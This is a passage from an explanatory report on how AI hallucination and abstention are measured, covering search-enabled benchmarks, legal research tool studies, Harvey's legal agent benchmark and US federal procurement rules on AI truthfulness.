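| | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
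|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| With search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| With search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

These models date from late 2025 and their makers have since replaced them several times, so the table is better evidence of the effect of search than of the quality of today's products.

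Web search prevents most invented references. On the research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. It does less to make the models' claims match the sources they cite. With search, 51.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims and 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's still went beyond the source or contradicted it.

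Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so a model might cite a paper after reading little more than its title and summary. Second, Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages, which are easier to summarize correctly, while GPT more often used the papers themselves. Part of Claude's lead may therefore come from choosing easier sources, and a specialist might prefer the harder ones.

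In two cases in the table, the error rate rose with search, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 Thinking in law and by 3.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding. Neither rise is strong evidence that search did harm. The legal rate is based on at most 1,500 claims from 100 conversations, so a two-point difference could easily be chance. The coding rise is about 20 more faulty responses out of 600, and 13 of those were in Elixir, the least familiar language for most programmers. If the effect is real, the most likely explanation is that search leads the model to replace a source it knows well with one it has only skimmed. GPT-5.2 Thinking would then gain little from search in law, because its references to famous cases were already mostly sound. Search still halved GPT-5.2 Thinking's errors in coding, so it does not always hurt there.

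Hallucination rates rose over the conversation in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, since some wrong references from the first turn came back later. For GPT-5.2 (without reasoning), 34 of 166 came back, but for Claude Opus 4.5 only 10 of 256 did, too few to explain much of the increase on their own. Follow-up questions may also be harder, because they ask for more detail. In coding, where follow-ups tended to narrow the task to a single function or bug, the rate fell.

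Turning reasoning on at the "low" setting cut GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in law from 46.4% to 28.8%. More reasoning after that brought no steady improvement (33.5% at "medium", 25.7% at "high"), and Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed within two points across all settings. More reasoning also tended to produce more citations, each of which could be wrong.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

A high hallucination rate on HalluHard could mean that models invent things or that they know the subject but get the details slightly wrong. To investigate this, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions. Some were about real but obscure subjects (for example, the dimensions of a painting by a little-known artist), and others were about subjects that do not exist (for example, the elevation of "Mount Everbriar").

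The models abstained much more often on invented subjects than on obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues guess that this is because an invented mountain does not appear in the training text, while an obscure painting appears just enough to make an answer seem possible. A model can therefore pass a test that relies on made-up names and still fabricate details about real but little-known court cases or drugs.

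The experiment also gives mixed support to AbstentionBench's finding that reasoning training reduces abstention. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning on than off, especially on the obscure facts, whereas DeepSeek's models abstained less with it on.

### Whether tests without search still matter

Companies now train their models to search, and most chatbot users have search available, so a closed-book test measures a situation many users never face. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 Thinking with search reaches 95.1% on SimpleQA. Since about 3% of the questions are faulty, models with search have almost no room left to improve on the test. On this view, a company that focuses on search is right to ignore a poor closed-book score.

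These tests are worth keeping partly for practical reasons. Many businesses run models on private systems with no web access, and even a model that can search has to notice that it doesn't know something before it looks it up. Another reason is that search leaves many errors in place, as HalluHard shows. However, HalluHard's own results without search come from an odd task, since few people would ask someone to cite legal authorities from memory, down to the page, and then rely on the answer. Those results are useful as a measure of fabrication under pressure, but a buyer whose product searches should look at the rows with search.

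Search can also introduce new falsehoods. In Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the rating company NewsGuard found that the rate at which chatbots spread false claims had doubled in a year. During that year, developers had given the chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. Either change could have raised the rate, because searching can turn up propaganda sites and declining to answer avoids repeating a false claim. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for 11 chatbots at more than 28% in January, based on ten false claims circulating at the time. By August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported a better result. NPR and two NewsGuard researchers asked chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on false stories pushed by China, Iran and Russia, and the chatbots did surprisingly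 well. The two tests used different questions and tools, so the better result may not reflect progress.

The quality of the evidence a model finds seems to matter more than its ability to search. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that leading models judged claims poorly even with search and advanced reasoning, but improved when researchers gave them a selection of good evidence. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union had staff at 22 public broadcasters assess news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news*, about 45% of the answers had a significant problem, most often with sourcing, and 12% of the quotations were inaccurate.

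### OpenAI's rates on everyday prompts

OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking look as though they describe a different model. The company used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had another model, with web access, look for factual errors. Aigazine, a technology site, gives these numbers from the system card's charts:

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
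|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* attributes the gap between the columns to most responses containing many claims. This fits the figures. If 0.8% of claims are wrong, 5.8% of responses can contain an error only if the average response has at least seven claims. If some of the errors are minor, the average must be higher. The 5.8%, or roughly one reply in 17, matters more to someone who asks a question and acts on the reply.

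The size of GPT-5.2 Thinking's improvement depends on which earlier model OpenAI compares it with. The launch announcement reports 30% fewer responses with errors than GPT-5.1 Thinking. But GPT-5.1 made errors more often than GPT-5, and the reduction relative to GPT-5 is only about 20%. The system card describes the new model only as on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

The rates also can't be compared with OpenAI's earlier ones. In the chart from the GPT-5 release, the thinking model had errors in 4.5% of claims and major errors in 4.8% of responses. A few months later, the figures under the same name were 1.1% and 7.3%. A better model could hardly cause such a large fall in the first rate and such a large rise in the second, so OpenAI had probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it divides responses into claims.

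Search helps on these prompts too. *GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran, 2025), a blog post that cites Mashable, gives an average hallucination rate of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking without browsing. This is most likely the share of responses with a major error, in which case search cuts it by nearly half. Without search, GPT-5.1 has a lower rate than GPT-5 (12.7% against 16.8%), the reverse of their order in the table.

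For later models, OpenAI has tended to publish changes without the underlying rates. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a site that tracks companies' claims, records that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult prompts about medicine, law and finance. That could be a fall from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 19%. If "fewer" refers to the number of wrong claims rather than their share of all claims, shorter answers would also lower that number. The same model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations where users had flagged an error. Such conversations are useful for finding faults, but they overrepresent the flagged model's errors, so a new model may look better on them than it would elsewhere.

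### How 0.8% and 38% can both be true

With search on, GPT-5.2 Thinking gets 0.8% of claims wrong by OpenAI's count, but its average failure rate on HalluHard is 38.2%. Most of the difference probably comes from the questions. Everyday replies contain many claims that a strong model almost never gets wrong, such as the capital of a country or what a mortgage is. If one claim in 44 were as hard as HalluHard's legal claims, with a 35.6% chance of failing, and the other 43 were always right, the overall error rate would be 0.8%.

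Subject matter alone doesn't explain HalluHard's higher hallucination rates. The GPT-5.2 system card reports a rate below 1% with browsing on conversations about law and regulation and four other topics, including tax and current events. HalluHard differs in requiring models to cite exact authorities. Its judge also discards easy background statements that carry no citation, while OpenAI's grader counts claims across the whole response.

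The two tests also fail claims for different reasons. OpenAI's test checks for factual errors. HalluHard fails a true claim if the source doesn't fully support it, and a correct account of a case if the page number is wrong. These faults may not matter to a user who only wants the right answer, but they would matter to a lawyer who has to file the citation with a court.

Smaller differences would shift the results in the same direction. OpenAI set reasoning to the maximum, while Fan and colleagues used the default, "medium". HalluHard's questions come in conversations of three turns, and its coding column counts whole responses. Both tests use language models as graders, and OpenAI warns that its graders may make mistakes. Nobody has run OpenAI's grader on HalluHard's answers, or HalluHard's grader on OpenAI's. Doing so would show how much of the gap comes from the grading and how much from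 the questions.

OpenAI's response rate is the better guide for a general office assistant, though it comes from the seller, and HalluHard is better for anything that has to cite sources. A buyer shouldn't average the two numbers or assume that only one is correct.

### Full Fact's daily questions

All these tests measure answers at one point in time, but a chatbot's answer can change from one day to the next. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began measuring these changes in its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested public matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

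In an earlier trial, the charity Full Fact asked chatbots about claims its reporters were checking, just before publishing its articles on them, and counted 39 major errors in five months. Most of the chatbots asked about an AI-generated picture of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight treated it as real.

In the benchmark, the chatbots were reliably accurate on many questions, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive topics. Their recurring faults were subtler, such as presenting old figures or policies as current. Several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones. In a few cases the answers were plainly inconsistent over time, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

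The confidence problem in the report's title is that a user who asks once can't tell whether they asked on a day when the chatbot was right or wrong. If a chatbot is wrong one day in five, a single check has an 80% chance of missing the fault. A changing answer is weaker evidence of fabrication here than in OpenAI's test with Adam Kalai's birthday, because the search results or the model itself may have changed overnight. Ten weeks of daily questions produce up to 1,540 answers per chatbot, but on only 22 questions, so the benchmark measures stability much better than general accuracy.

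Full Fact grades answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. It gives some credit for admitting doubt, since transparency includes communicating uncertainty and acknowledging limitations, and timeliness includes recognizing that information may be out of date. None of the five criteria counts abstentions separately. A chatbot that replied "I don't know the current figure" could do well on transparency, but the criteria don't specify how much better that reply should score than a confident wrong figure.

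## Legal research tools: testing a finished product before buying it

A law firm that buys an AI research tool gets a language model, a database of legal documents, a search system that picks documents for the model to read, and the vendor's own instructions. A fault in any of these can produce a false answer, so the model's leaderboard rank is a poor guide to the tool's error rate. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested finished products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that have long dominated US legal research. The error rates are out of date because the tests were run in spring 2024, but the way the researchers sorted the answers is still useful.

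### The Stanford study

The team, based mainly at Stanford, publicly registered 202 questions before running any of them, so that nobody could choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. One of the 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels.

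Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research both search case law and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only articles about legal practice by the company's own lawyers. The researchers graded every response by hand, checking whether it was correct and whether its citations supported it. These are their examples for a question about whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage:

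| Response | Category |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Accurate |
| No, there is no such right | Hallucinated (false statement) |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* | Hallucinated (the case doesn't support the claim) |
| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| "I'm sorry, but I cannot answer that question" | Incomplete |

The third response is true, but a lawyer who relied on it would cite a case about police questioning.

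The "incomplete" category distinguishes two tools with similar hallucination rates. In the table below, the last column is calculated from the others, and Practical Law's hallucination rate is 100% minus its other two figures.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
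| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | About 19% | About 50% |

Practical Law hallucinated on about the same share of questions as Lexis+ AI, but it answered less than a third as many accurately. Its hallucination rate was no higher because it left most questions without a usable answer, and about half of its full answers were faulty. Its small database explains much of this. The "incomplete" category is somewhat broader than abstention, because it also covers irrelevant answers and correct ones without a citation.

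GPT-4, included for comparison, hallucinated more often than any of the three products, so its rate was above 33%. The comparison favors the products because GPT-4 had no search and its instructions included "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", which discourages abstention. The study therefore can't show how much a legal database adds to a chatbot that can search the web and is allowed to say it doesn't know.

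Longer answers are also more likely to count as hallucinated, because one false statement is enough. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219. At the same error rate per word, if Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, about 26% of them would have contained a hallucination instead of 17%. On this rough estimate, length explains about half the gap between the two tools.

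The products listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could often work out what had caused a hallucination. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. A stronger model would probably have helped Westlaw more, while Lexis+ AI needed better search.

Westlaw also stated some rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw added citations in a second step and left out any that its own system had flagged as bad law. If so, a safeguard was hiding the evidence a lawyer needed to catch the error, and testing the language model alone would not have revealed the problem.

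### The dispute with the vendors

The preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) quotes the claims that prompted the study. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters had bought, advertised "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters claimed to avoid them, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

Part of the disagreement is about what "hallucination" means. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. LexisNexis's claim was about linked citations, and its tool did link to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case by a different judge. That citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that its link worked.

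The narrow definition has some value to a law firm, since courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that don't exist. But an invented case is the easiest kind of error to catch, because a quick search finds nothing. A lawyer has to read a real case to discover that it held the opposite of what the tool claims. The broader definition is better for a buyer, and a vendor that uses the narrow one should at least say so in its advertising.

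Thomson Reuters also has a reasonable objection to the choice of product. Judging the company by Ask Practical Law AI would be unfair if customers used a different tool to research case law. The researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024 and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research only in late May. Thomson Reuters had sold the Westlaw tool to law firms but had not made it generally available for research. However, the company marketed the Practical Law database for general legal research, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated more than Ask Practical Law AI.

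Magesh and colleagues accept that their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use, where questions may be easier. They wanted to test whether the problem had been solved, as the advertising implied, and a 17% failure rate on realistic questions is enough to show that it hadn't. Only the vendors know what their customers ask, so only they could publish an everyday rate.

Thomson Reuters (2026) now argues that tests with predefined answers miss much of legal work, because a response can identify the right doctrine but apply it incorrectly. This is a good objection to multiple-choice tests, but it has less force against the Stanford study, in which people with legal training read whole answers and marked misapplied law as an error.

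### Independent tests with the vendors' cooperation

Vals AI compared legal AI products with human lawyers in two 2025 reports. The February report covered seven tasks, such as summarizing documents. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, performed best, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Thomson Reuters took part with its CoCounsel product.

Vals AI's October report, *VLAIR*, finally covered legal research, testing Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ordinary ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. At least one major vendor took part but then didn't want its results published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors can withdraw once they know their scores, the published results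 will tend to look better than the market as a whole.

LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four products scored within four points of each other. The specialist tools therefore had little or no overall advantage over ChatGPT. Accuracy makes up 50% of the score, authoritativeness 40% and appropriateness 10%. Vals AI's *Alexi* (2025), a page about one of the products, lists accuracy as 80% for Alexi and 71% for the lawyers.

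None of the three weights specifically rewards abstaining well, and at least one vendor treats abstention as a defect. In a press release, Alexi advertised a 99% response rate and said ChatGPT's non-response rate was four times higher than its own. On 200 questions, Alexi would have left roughly two unanswered and ChatGPT eight. Alexi's accuracy was 80%, so nearly all of its lost marks must have come from answers it gave. Its extra responses are an advantage only if most of them were right, and the press release doesn't show whether they were.

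### Harvey's benchmark and the zero for a hallucination

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark tests longer work. Harvey says each task supplies the documents for one client's matter and asks for finished legal work, which is checked against an expert rubric. Artificial Analysis runs its own version on 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas. Each rubric has 44 to 90 pass-or-fail criteria, with a median of 55.

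*Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the benchmark's July launch version, which counted a task as passed only if the model met every criterion. Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2% of tasks passed, although it met 93.6% of the individual criteria, and 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks. Version 1.1 keeps this standard and also gives a score of zero to work containing even one material hallucination.

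A hallucination here is a statement that contradicts the client's documents, attributes something to them that they don't contain, or makes a specific claim about the matter with no basis in them. It is material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Minor errors don't affect the score. One AI judge flags possible hallucinations, and a second, more skeptical judge rechecks each flag and dismisses the weak ones.

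Harvey's earlier *BigLaw Bench Hallucinations* divides the number of sentences with a hallucinated claim by the total number of sentences in a response. One invented fact in a 100-sentence memo would give a rate of 1%, but it can now make a response fail the whole task. In studies with legal experts, Harvey found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which of two otherwise thorough pieces of work the experts preferred. The stricter rule also makes practical sense because a lawyer who finds one invented fact in a memo has to recheck the rest.

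These are five of the leading entries on Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, all at the "max" setting:

| Entry | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (with fallback) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

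Muse Spark 1.3 meets more criteria than any other entry in the top 15 but comes tenth, most likely because of its hallucinations.

The first two rows come close to comparing a product with its bare model. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes the product as GPT-6 Astra with settings, tools and context for legal work, and version 6.2 presumably uses GPT-6.2 Astra in the same way. The product leads by 5.8 points, or seven of the 120 tasks, but each system was run only once, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. OpenAI now advertises it in *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026). A claim to first place is much easier to check than a claim to be "hallucination-free", but the product still earned no credit on nearly four fifths of the tasks.

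The hallucination column calls for caution because the model that checks for hallucinations, GPT-6 Sol, is made by OpenAI. Every OpenAI entry in the top 15 has at most 0.09 material hallucinations per task, and every other entry has at least 0.36. The gap may well be real. Artificial Analysis chose GPT-6 Sol after comparing it with other checkers, and found minimal bias in the three rubric judges, which come from different companies. But the hallucination check relies on one company's model and can reduce a task's score to zero, so it would be worth having lawyers recheck a sample.

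Vals AI's own run, *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), has no such hallucination check and ranks the models very differently. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.08%, and GPT-6.2 Astra is twelfth with 16.25%. Vals AI also used different judges and gave the models more tools, so the difference can't be attributed to the hallucination rule alone. It warns against comparing the two sets of scores.

The check's biggest limitation for anyone choosing a research tool is that it doesn't cover citations to case law and statutes. A memo could cite an invented precedent and still pass, unless a rubric criterion happened to catch the error. The Stanford method covers that failure, so a buyer needs both kinds of test.

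### What happens to a model that flags a gap

With AA-Omniscience's fixed deduction, a model gains by declining whenever it is less than 50% sure. Harvey's benchmark works differently. Suppose a contract's renewal date is somewhere in the documents but the model can't find it. The rubric has 55 criteria, one of which requires the date, and the model has met the other 54. It can flag the gap or guess. Assume that flagging it fails the criterion, and that a wrong date is a material hallucination:

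| Scoring rule | Flags the gap | Guesses right | Guesses wrong | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 98% | 100% | 98% | Above zero |
| The same, minus one criterion per false statement | 98% | 100% | 96% | Above 50% |
| Share of criteria met, but zero for a hallucination | 98% | 100% | 0 | Above 98% |
| Every criterion required, and zero for a hallucination | 0 | 100% | 0 | Above zero |
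| One missed criterion allowed, and zero for a hallucination | 100% | 100% | 0 | Never |

The fourth row is the official score. In this example it rewards guessing just as plain accuracy does, even though it looks far harsher than a fixed deduction. The honest model already scores zero for missing one criterion, so a wrong guess could not lower its score. The last row is the "near-pass rate", which Artificial Analysis also publishes. It rewards the model for flagging the gap, so it is useful alongside the official score to a buyer who wants that behavior.

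The official rule works much better when the date isn't in the documents at all. A fair rubric wouldn't require the date, so a model that flagged it as missing could still get full marks, while one that invented a date would get zero. A rubric could also require the model to flag the missing date. Under either version, a second hallucination wouldn't lower the score further, whereas a fixed deduction for each hallucination would.

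Giving up on a whole task also scores zero, the same as submitting work with a material hallucination. A program that always gave up would come last or tie for last, whereas it would have placed fourth in the first AA-Omniscience ranking. Artificial Analysis leaves abandoned tasks out of the hallucination count, so a low count can be interpreted only alongside the pass rate.

Requiring work to meet every criterion also makes the score sensitive to mistakes in the rubric. Before version 1.1, Harvey removed 17 criteria that were impossible to meet. If each was in a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks had been impossible to pass. Each practice area has only five tasks, so a tax or bankruptcy firm would learn more by trying a product on a few dozen of its own closed matters and having its lawyers check the citations.

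## Government rules on accuracy and uncertainty in purchased AI

In December 2025, the White House told US federal agencies to put a truthfulness requirement into their contracts for language models. The requirement includes acknowledging uncertainty, which seems to call for abstention, but it sets no maximum error rate and specifies no test.

### The 2025 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on July 23, 2025. It allows agencies to buy only language models developed in accordance with two "unbiased AI principles". The first, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The second, truth-seeking, requires that when users want facts or analysis, models be truthful, prioritize accuracy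 and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

Read narrowly, that last condition concerns gaps in the evidence, while SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test gaps in the model's knowledge. Reliable information about the heating value of coal coke exists, even if a particular model never learned it. A model that invents a value breaks the requirement to be truthful, but the uncertainty requirement doesn't clearly apply. It applies much better to AbstentionBench's question about who will host the 2050 Olympics, which nobody can answer yet. The order is ambiguous, though, and "reliable information" could also mean whatever the model has access to.

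Acknowledging uncertainty is also different from abstaining. The wrong answer "Probably Virgil van Dijk" acknowledges uncertainty, but SimpleQA's grader marks it as incorrect rather than as an abstention. A model could attach a warning to every guess, and arguably comply better with the order, without changing its three-way score.

Under the order, contracts must require vendors to comply with both principles. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor didn't comply and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable period, the vendor pays for removing the system. The order also gave the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to write guidance that allowed for technical limitations and wasn't too prescriptive. This may be why the guidance contains no numbers.

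### What a vendor must supply

The guidance came out on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), usually known as M-26-04, covers any language model an agency buys, including one inside a larger product. It exempts national security systems, and agencies don't have to apply it to models they get under a free open-source license. Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

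| Required item | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | The developer's usual document on proper and improper uses |
| Model, system or data cards | Summaries of training, risks and safeguards, often with benchmark scores |
| Resources for users | Tutorials, developer guides or similar help |
| A way to give feedback | A contact or general inbox for reporting outputs that violate the principles |

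None of these has to include a hallucination rate. Anthropic's system cards, which give separate shares of correct, incorrect and unsure answers, would meet the second requirement. A card that gave only accuracy would also meet it, and one without any test of factual knowledge probably would too.

An agency that wants more assurance can request further information. Some of these optional items are much more useful than the required ones, such as the standing instructions that tell the model what to do when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Li and Gu found with their two-sentence prompt that such instructions can matter a great deal. An agency can also request details of training that affects factual accuracy, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and any controls that a reseller has added.

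The optional item closest to a three-way score is a set of benchmark results on a model's "bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy when provided with ambiguous versus straightforward questions". AbstentionBench similarly mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. But because of the "or", a vendor can supply only a helpfulness score, and a helpfulness benchmark may well favor a model that always answers.

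### Deadlines and breaches

Most of the deadlines in M-26-04 apply to agencies. Vendors supply their documents when they bid or when an agency changes an existing contract.

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| From December 11, 2025 | New solicitations and orders for language models include terms on the two principles |
| By March 11, 2026 | Agencies update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles |
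| Before extending an existing contract | Agencies add the terms where practicable |
| December 11, 2027 | The memorandum expires unless OMB decides otherwise |

A single false answer does not automatically breach the contract. The memorandum advises agencies to make the documentation requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that an agency can end the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a problem it has identified. The clearest breaches are therefore withholding the required documents and refusing to fix a known fault. Neither the order nor the memorandum specifies an abstention rate, an error rate or a benchmark, so a vendor can't tell from them how many wrong answers would be too many.

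Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The text supports both criticisms. A vendor chooses which benchmark results go into its card, and an agency can easily cite "where practicable" as a reason to leave an old contract unchanged. Self-evaluation is a particular problem for hallucinations because a vendor can choose both the test and the denominator to make its hallucination rate look better.

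### The General Services Administration's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies use to buy goods and services. It issued a first draft of its AI clause on March 6, 2026, and a revised draft on June 17 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). GSA released the final text in late September. The clause took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", which lets GSA use it before formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It covers chatbots, agents and document tools if the language model is a material feature and handles government data.

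The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), copied much of the executive order. GSA then changed several of the relevant terms. The right-hand column is based on Will's article on the news site FedScoop, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the system is truthful and prioritizes accuracy | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model respond to factual questions and prioritize accuracy |
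| Uncertainty | Acknowledge it where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory | The same |
| Government testing | Automated tests of bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors | The same |
| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

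The sentence about factual answers no longer includes the word "truthful", though the government can still test for truthfulness. A contractor could now cite its training methods and system instructions as reasonable efforts even if the model still fabricated often. A high error rate would be evidence that those efforts failed, which is weaker than evidence that the contractor never made them.

#### Refusals in the March draft

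The March draft also barred the system from refusing to produce outputs because of the contractor's "discretionary policies". In *GSA's New AI Clause*, the law firm Baker Botts saw a conflict between this rule and the truthfulness requirement, because developers add many refusals in areas where a model can't answer reliably. Removing those refusals could produce more false answers.

The conflict arises with a policy such as "never estimate a drug dose". It hardly affects a model that declines a question because it doesn't know the answer, since company policy isn't the reason. But a benchmark that counts both kinds of refusal as "not attempted" couldn't show whether a contractor was breaking the refusal rule or following the truthfulness requirement. The refusal rule was part of a broad license to use the system for any lawful government purpose. By June, GSA had pulled back from that license,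 according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

#### Tests that the government runs

For anyone who wants a three-way score, the most promising part of the clause is the government's right to test the system itself. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explains that the tests apply to the system as deployed and configured for its users, and the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools for running them. Testing the deployed system can catch errors that a test of the bare model would miss, as in the Stanford legal study. Government testing also partly answers Hickok's complaint about self-evaluation.

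However, the clause allows the government to test but doesn't require it to, and it lets the government choose the factors. The March draft treated the government's questions and methods as the government's own data, which it didn't have to disclose. Secrecy stops vendors from training on the questions, but it also stops them from finding faulty reference answers. An agency could give vendors the scoring rule and a few sample questions without revealing the rest.

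#### Reporting a less truthful model

A contractor has seven days to report a material change that materially "degrades performance or truthfulness". This is where three-way counts would be most useful, but the clause doesn't define degraded truthfulness. Consider how Artificial Analysis's results for two Claude models would look if the second replaced the first under a federal contract:

| Measure | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Change in truthfulness |
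|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 67.2% | Better |
| Net score | 43 | 43 | Level |
| Wrong answers per 100 | 22 | 24 | Worse |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% | Much worse |

A contractor could honestly report any of these four conclusions. The number of wrong answers seems the most natural measure of truthfulness, but the same update also gives users more right answers. The parties could avoid the argument by agreeing on a measure and a threshold for material change when they sign the contract.

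The seven-day period also starts only when the contractor identifies the change, as Zava points out, so the agency may hear about it only after the new version is in use. The rule gives contractors an incentive not to count wrong answers separately, because they are then less likely to identify a rise they would have to report.

Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both versions for 30 days, or 15 for a minor update. An agency with a set of questions ready could run it on both models and compare the shares of correct answers, abstentions and fabrications. Access is less certain when another company controls the model. If that company retires it, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and try to provide the replacement once it becomes available.

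### Criticism of the principles, and the reply

Critics have mostly attacked the neutrality principle. The law firm Venable, in *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), asked how the government would define "ideological dogmas". Software companies objected that they couldn't control other companies' models. Palantir, which sells data platforms, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of someone else's "probabilistic AI system", as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Palantir's objection is fair against a guarantee of neutrality or truth, but weaker against a duty to measure errors, because a reseller can count a model's wrong answers without access to its training.

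The executive order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that threatens reliable AI. All three of its examples concern race or gender, and none involves an invented court case or a wrong dose. The political worry is that an administration that dislikes a true answer could call it ideological, and a company that depends on federal contracts might change its model in response.

The administration replies that ideology was already making models less accurate. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection from biased outputs. The order cites a model that it says changed the race or sex of historical figures in images because of its training, which is a factual failure. The order applies only to federal purchases, on the ground that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI in the private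 market. It could still affect private buyers, because a developer that sells one model to everyone may adjust it for all its customers.

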